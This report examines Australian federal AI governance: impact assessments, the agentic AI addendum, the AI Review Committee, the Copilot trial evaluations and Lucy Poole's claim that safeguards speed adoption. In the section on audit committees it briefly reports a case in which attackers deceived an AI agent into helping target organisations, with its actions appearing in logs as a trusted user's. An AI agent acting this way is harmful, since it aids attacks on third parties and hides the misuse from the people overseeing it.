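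If the inherent risk is high, the agency's accountable official must receive the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the remaining risks. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the agency must report the use case to the DTA only "once an agency has decided to deploy" it. The report helps the DTA keep track of high-risk AI, but it may arrive too late to influence the decision.

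After deployment, the agency must monitor the system and recheck the assessment if the system's scope, use or operation changes materially, for example if the agency starts using the risk ratings to close cases automatically. Agencies should also watch for changes by suppliers. High-risk systems need a review at least every 12 months. The pilot did not test rechecking, because none of its use cases changed enough to require it.

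### The technical standard and agentic AI

The DTA released a separate AI technical standard in July 2025, which covers how agencies design, run and eventually retire AI systems. According to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*, it has three phases:

- In "Discover", agencies define the system's purpose, check for bias and test how it copes with deliberate attempts to make it fail.
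- In "Operate", they launch it securely and monitor its performance.
- In "Retire", they shut it down in a controlled way and keep the data that the law requires.

Poole said the standard "isn't about adding more processes to its users" because it should fit into what agencies already do. That may be true for an agency with strong testing and monitoring, but an agency without them would have to create new processes or leave parts of the standard unmet.

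In her April 2026 speech, Poole said the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) was planning an addendum on agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions across tools and workflows. The DTA (2026) published it on 4 June. The triage system would come under the addendum if it could open an investigation or send a notice by itself. Under the DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, agencies must assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic AI.

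Agencies do not have to follow the technical standard, so the word "must" is weaker here than in the AI policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* states that agencies using agentic AI "are expected" to apply both documents. The policy still requires an impact assessment and an accountable owner for each in-scope agentic system.

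### The AI Review Committee

For some use cases, agencies also get outside advice from the AI Review Committee. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) gave it three kinds of work:

- new use cases with a high residual risk, before deployment
- new use cases that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel, before deployment
- serious AI incidents, after the agency has finished its own response.

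The committee's first category depends on residual risk, while the duty to report to the DTA depends on inherent risk. If the triage system started as high-risk and the agency judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to medium, it would still have to report the system to the DTA. But the system would go to the committee only if the agency also considered it sensitive, complex or novel. An agency that overestimates its safeguards could therefore miss the review that might expose the mistake. Staff in the pilot had trouble with this judgement. Basing referral on inherent risk would avoid the problem, though it would give the committee more cases.

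Chris Fechner, the DTA's chief executive, chairs the six-member committee. The others are Kate Conroy of the AI Safety Institute, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind, National Cyber Security Coordinator Michelle McGuinness, Jo Talbot of the Australian Public Service Commission and Andrew Watson, the Australian Taxation Office's chief data officer. The members have relevant expertise, but all work for the federal government. Watson's agency uses AI heavily and could have cases before the committee.

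Before the committee existed, iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* contrasted the plan to choose only public servants as members with an earlier independent review of the APS. That review, led by former Telstra chief executive David Thodey, had urged the service to "look out, not in".

New South Wales took a different approach, as Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* shows:

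| | Federal committee | New South Wales committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Chris Fechner, chief executive of the DTA | Ed Santow, a university professor and former Human Rights Commissioner |
| Members | Six, all from the federal government | Twelve, of whom two are state officials |
| Main trigger for review | High residual risk, or a case the agency considers sensitive, complex or novel | High or critical risk under the state's framework; referral is compulsory |
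| Force of advice | Non-binding | Non-binding |

New South Wales agencies also have less control over the rating that triggers a review. The state's framework generates the risk level and a list of compulsory checks from an agency's answers, according to Apolitical. In iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the state government described the new process as replacing "lengthy, subjective self-assessments". A fixed formula should make ratings more consistent, but it depends on accurate answers and may misjudge an unusual AI system. Outside committee members add independence, but an agency in either system can reject the committee's advice.

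The Digital Transformation Agency concluded that the pilot "did not provide strong evidence" for central oversight of high-risk use cases, because agencies had reported only two. It suggested reconsidering if the number grew. The agency published this finding in November 2025, the same month the government announced a central federal committee. Two cases are too few to show whether central review is needed, especially since staff may have underrated the risks of others. The government could reasonably set up a committee before many risky systems arrived, but it could not cite the pilot as proof that one would help.

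At the committee's launch, Poole defended the limits on its role, saying that agencies "remain responsible for identifying, assessing, managing and monitoring the risks" of their use cases. This is a fair argument for non-binding advice, since an agency could otherwise blame the committee for approving a system that later caused harm. But it is not a reason for all the members to come from government, since outside experts could also give non-binding advice, as they do in New South Wales.

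Publishing the committee's advice would put some pressure on agencies to follow it. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) promised to release the committee's terms of reference after a first meeting in late June 2026, along with communiqués from future meetings. As of early December, no terms of reference, communiqué or first case appears to be public. The DTA's *About the AI Review Committee* describes the committee's remit but gives no rules for conflicts of interest and does not state whether an agency must explain why it rejects the committee's advice.

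### Parliament's call for mandatory rules

Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit had already asked for stronger oversight when the DTA released its pilot findings. In its February 2025 report, "Proceed with caution", the committee expressed "very grave concern" about what could happen without effective and coordinated governance of AI, according to MLex's *Australian lawmakers express 'very grave concern' over public-sector AI use* (2025).

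The committee recommended that the government convene a working group within 12 months to consider mandatory rules across the federal public sector, possible legislation and who would enforce them. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* also includes recommendations to ban AI surveillance of public sector staff and set clear thresholds for AI's role in decisions.

Version 2.0 provides some of this by making impact assessments and staff training compulsory for the agencies it covers. However, the policy is not legislation, and the impact assessment leaves each agency to judge how large a part AI should play in a particular decision.

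The audit committee also wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, established by law, to approve rules for public sector use and report annually on AI across the federal government. Parliament has since had a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its final report drew responses from industry in November 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. A select committee normally ends when it delivers its final report, so it cannot provide the continuous oversight the audit committee recommended.

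## Poole's case for adopting AI with safeguards

Poole argues that safeguards help government adopt AI, because agencies will move faster if they are confident they can control what they deploy. An early test was the 2024 trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the federal government's first trial of a generative AI tool. She presented it as safe experimentation.

### The Copilot trial

Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts and summarises text, and can draw on a worker's emails, files and meeting transcripts. In a release from the Digital Transformation Agency (2024), Poole said the agency had looked for a tool that would let staff experiment "in a safe and responsible way" with little disruption to their work.

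The main technical safeguard was that Copilot could retrieve only what the user already had permission to open. This works if an agency has set its permissions correctly. If someone saved a personnel file in a folder the whole department could open, most staff would never come across it, but Copilot could find it in seconds. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Executive summary* of the evaluation warned that Copilot could magnify poor data security.

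The consultancy Nous Group evaluated the trial with the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). They surveyed participants before, during and after the trial, and received 831 responses to the final survey. According to the DTA's *Employee-related outcomes*, 86% of respondents wanted to keep Copilot, but only about one in three used it daily, and another 46% used it a few times a week. Staff may want to keep a tool that they use only to summarise one long meeting a week, especially when their agency pays for it.

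Users estimated that Copilot saved them 1.1 hours a day on summarising information, 1.0 on first drafts, 0.9 on meeting minutes and 0.8 on searching. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity* describes these estimates as a likely upper bound because they assume that staff do each task every day. The evaluators also calculated the figures from broad time brackets, so they are less precise than the decimal places suggest.

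Staff lost some of this time checking the results. Copilot sometimes produced plausible but false statements, and some users read whole documents to find the errors. Up to 7% of respondents said Copilot added time to a task, most often when making slides. In a separate survey at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 60% of participants said they had to make moderate to significant edits.

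The participants were not typical public servants. They volunteered or their agencies chose them, and 73% of those who answered the first survey were already optimistic about Copilot, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B*. Service delivery staff make up about a quarter of the APS but gave only 4% of the final responses, while IT staff gave 22%, more than four times their share of the workforce. The trial therefore produced little evidence about AI in service delivery, where public servants deal most directly with the public.

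In the survey during the trial, 61% of managers could not confidently tell when their staff had used Copilot. These managers cannot give AI-written work extra scrutiny unless staff say they used Copilot.

The trial cost more than $1.2 million, according to Information Age. Some participants worried that the public service would become dependent on Microsoft. The DTA's chief executive told a Senate committee in August 2024 that the deal would not lock it in.

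### Conflicting figures from the trial

Several figures from the trial changed meaning between the evaluation and the announcement:

| Claim in the DTA's release | What the evaluation recorded |
|---|---|
| 77% of participants were "satisfied" | 77% of the 330 people who answered both the first and last surveys were "optimistic" |
| Participants saved an average of an hour a day on notes and administration (Poole) | Users estimated savings of around an hour a day on each of a few tasks, as a likely upper bound |
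| 40% of the saved time went to activities such as mentoring and team building (Poole) | 40% of respondents said they could move some time to higher-value work |

The first change began in the evaluation, which used both words for the same result. The third change is a clear error. If 40% of the saved time had gone to mentoring and team building, someone who saved an hour would have spent 24 minutes on them, but the evaluation did not measure how much time anyone moved to these activities.

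Sources disagree on the size of the trial. The release gave over 7,600 staff and more than 60 agencies, and the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) elsewhere gave over 7,769 licences and almost 60 agencies. But the DTA's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) gave nearly 5,765 licences and 56 agencies, and its list of participants names only 45. Press reports differ because they relied on different DTA documents. Information Age used the higher number of staff, while iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* used the lower number of licences. The percentages come from the surveys, so they do not depend on which total is right.

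### What Treasury found

Treasury joined the trial late, after the May 2024 budget, and had its own evaluation. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covered 218 staff over 14 weeks. It found no clear evidence that Copilot improved the results of their work, though Copilot helped with basic tasks such as taking minutes and finding information. Copilot also helped some neurodivergent and part-time staff, for example by summarising meetings they had missed.

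Only 22% of those who answered Treasury's final survey used Copilot at least four times a week. Staff reported invented content, unhelpful answers and difficulty working across several programs at once. The evaluators thought people who disliked Copilot were less likely to answer the surveys, so these results may be too favourable.

The evaluators calculated that a mid-level public servant would need to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a licence. This break-even point is low, but Treasury did not measure whether staff reached it. The calculation also excludes the cost of training.

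The Australian Treasury attributed some of Copilot's limits to the department's own security environment. Safeguards made the tool less useful in this case, which suggests that they do not always help adoption. The restrictions may still have been justified, because Treasury handles sensitive economic information.

Neither Australian evaluation had a comparison group. Two later British trials had stronger designs. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed a comparison group for *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), and the Department for Business and Trade (2025) chose some of its participants at random. The Business and Trade trial found time savings but no evidence of higher productivity.

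The Australian results are for Copilot as it was in 2024. Microsoft updated it 60 times between the start of the trial and the final evaluation report. AI now has a wider role in government. In an August speech, Poole (2026) listed drafting, triage, analysis, risk detection, coding and correspondence among its everyday uses in the public sector. She also said IP Australia had spent about eight years building specialist AI into its patent process.

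### From brakes to integration

Poole gave her best-known version of the argument in August 2025, when she repeated a remark by Liming Zhu of CSIRO's Data61: "Brakes don't slow us down—they help us go faster." She said standards and assurance tools give agencies the confidence to speed up, as brakes do for a driver who trusts them.

In this comparison, a safeguard could help because an agency that can detect errors and switch a system off risks less by trying it. But the safeguard has to work and staff have to know when to use it, because completing a form does not enable an agency to stop a faulty system.

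Poole's examples did not test whether safeguards lead agencies to adopt AI sooner. She said the National Library could transcribe an hour of recorded oral history in 90 seconds. At that rate, its 58,000 hours of recordings would take about two months of continuous processing. This is a large gain, but a mistranscribed interview usually does little harm, and Poole did not say that any safeguard had led the library to adopt AI sooner.

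In November 2025, after the launch of the APS AI Plan, Poole wrote that faster adoption and responsible use "are not opposing forces" and that each supports the other. This claim goes further than the comparison with brakes because it leaves little room for conflict between the two. They can conflict in practice, at least in the short term. During the pilot of the impact assessment, for example, agency lawyers usually needed several weeks to give advice.

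By April 2026, Poole had shifted her emphasis away from how fast agencies could adopt AI. She told a data and digital governance summit that "How well can we integrate?" was now a more useful question. Integration meant fitting AI to an agency's data, existing systems and lines of responsibility, as in her example of a tool that triages compliance cases. She said agencies were moving slowly because they had different service obligations and tolerances for risk, and old systems to work around, not because they lacked intent.

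She cited a study by the consultancy Kearney that found organisations in heavily regulated sectors in the United States can spend 60 to 80% of their IT budgets keeping old systems running. She said Australia faced a similar challenge, but that estimates of its cost still relied largely on assumptions.

In the same speech, Poole warned that agencies should design services to be accessible from the start and use automated tools only to support that work. AI can write alt text, the image description that screen-reader software reads aloud to blind users. For a photo of a public servant helping someone apply for a payment, it might produce "two people talking at a desk", which is accurate but leaves out the reason the photo is on the page. An automated check could still pass the page because the image has alt text.

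### What Poole asked audit committees to check

On 17 July 2026, Poole (2026) spoke to the chairs of agencies' audit committees, which advise agency heads on risk and internal controls. Her main message was that agencies remain responsible for how they use AI bought from suppliers. She wanted committees to look for evidence that controls work. She said a single check before deployment was not enough, and that committees needed a current view of which tools staff were using, who owned the risks and whether a system's performance was changing.

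She suggested checking whether an agency's strategic position, which had been due in June, "could belong to any agency". If so, it probably contained too little about the agency that wrote it. A committee should be able to tell from the document whether the agency's ambitions match its capability, and whether managers know when to expand, change or stop an experiment.

She also asked committees to look at running costs. A business case may cover the licence, integration and first round of training but leave out monitoring, maintenance and the eventual shutdown. An agency that buys a tool to sort letters, for example, must keep paying people to check its work for errors and retest it when the supplier changes the model. In August she added that AI bills can rise even as the price of each use falls, because agencies use AI more.

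For agentic AI, Poole asked what an agency allows the system to do, how the agency limits that authority, and whether it can reconstruct events if someone challenges the result. She mentioned a case in which attackers deceived an AI agent into helping them target organisations. An activity log may not reveal such misuse, because every action can appear to come from a trusted user. Agencies therefore need to limit an agent's permissions in advance as well as record what it does.

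These tests are more demanding than those in the AI policy. An agency can meet the policy's deadline for a strategic position with a generic document.

### The tax office audit and the trust surveys

Poole's strongest evidence for closer checking came from an audit by the Australian National Audit Office, which examines federal agencies independently of the government. By her account, the audit found that the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for governing AI over the life of its systems were only partly effective, and that the office had no way to measure whether its automation and AI strategy was working. The tax office accepted all seven of the audit's recommendations.

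Poole said the tax office was ahead of most agencies in many ways, because its arrangements were mature enough to audit. She concluded that an agency can have a framework without having evidence that it works. The example supports her call for better evidence, but not the claim that safeguards speed up adoption, since the tax office was already using AI widely while its controls were incomplete.

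She also said the latest OECD trust survey showed that Australians' trust in the federal government had risen and was above the OECD average. She gave no figures. Trust in government can rise for many reasons unrelated to AI, so the result cannot show that transparency statements or accountable officials made a difference.

The other finding she cited on trust fits the policy's reasoning less well. She said researchers describe Australia's pattern as "sceptical adoption", in which people use AI a lot but have limited trust in it. If so, distrust has not stopped people from using AI themselves. It could still limit government's use of AI, because people usually cannot opt out when an agency uses AI on their tax return or visa application, as they can with a chatbot, and may respond with complaints, legal challenges or political pressure. Researchers would need to survey people about those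 uses specifically to show whether safeguards reassure them.

### Do safeguards speed up adoption?

The best Australian evidence for Poole's claim comes from the Copilot evaluation. Staff were unsure whether they had to disclose using Copilot, who was accountable for its output, and how freedom of information law applied. The Digital Transformation Agency listed this uncertainty as a barrier to use, particularly for meeting transcripts. If a transcript might become public, people may prefer not to record the meeting. A clear rule would remove that doubt and could increase use.

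But this evidence supports only the case for clear rules, which is narrower than Poole's. A page of guidance could tell staff how to handle transcripts. That does not mean a long impact assessment or a committee review would also speed things up. Those may be worth having because they prevent harm, even if they cause delay.

Some safeguards may have been necessary but delayed or limited staff use of Copilot during the trial. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, some agencies held back their Copilot licences until they had finished internal security assessments. Some also missed new features because of security requirements or their own update schedules.

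In August 2026 Poole said that trust and pace "are not competing objectives", but also that people will find ways around governance that is slow or disconnected from their work. In July she had described "shadow AI", in which staff under pressure use consumer AI tools because the official ones are too slow, too limited or unavailable. An agency that bans a tool without offering a good alternative may therefore no longer know how its staff use AI. She proposed making the safe option the easy one, with clear thresholds and simple ways to escalate a problem.

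The Copilot trial offers limited support for this. Participants described Copilot as safer than other forms of AI, yet 16% of those who answered the final survey also used other generative AI products for work. Of these, 44% said the other products met their needs better. The Digital Transformation Agency did not report whether their agencies had approved those products, so the 16% is not a measure of shadow AI. The results suggest that staff will keep using other products if an approved tool meets their needs less well.

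Other obstacles may matter more than safeguards. Many participants could not use Copilot in Outlook because they had an older version of the program, which no AI policy would have fixed. Skills mattered too. Of the people who had three or more kinds of training, 75% were confident using Copilot, compared with 47% of those who had one. Training may not explain the whole gap, because keen users may have sought out more of it. Poole has named old systems, skills and funding as obstacles.

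No published study appears to compare how quickly agencies adopt AI with and without the policy's safeguards. This would be difficult because the policy took effect on the same day for all the agencies it binds. Corporate Commonwealth entities, which are not required to follow the policy, could serve as a rough comparison group, but they differ from departments in their work and funding. As the new assessments begin, the DTA could also ask agencies to record how long each use case takes from proposal to deployment and what caused any delay.

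Even then, speed would be an incomplete measure. If an assessment leads an agency to drop a system that would have treated people unfairly, the safeguard has worked, although the agency has adopted less AI. Poole allowed for this in her August speech, saying that a promising pilot may turn out to need better data or stronger controls before it can expand, and that finding this out early "is not failure".
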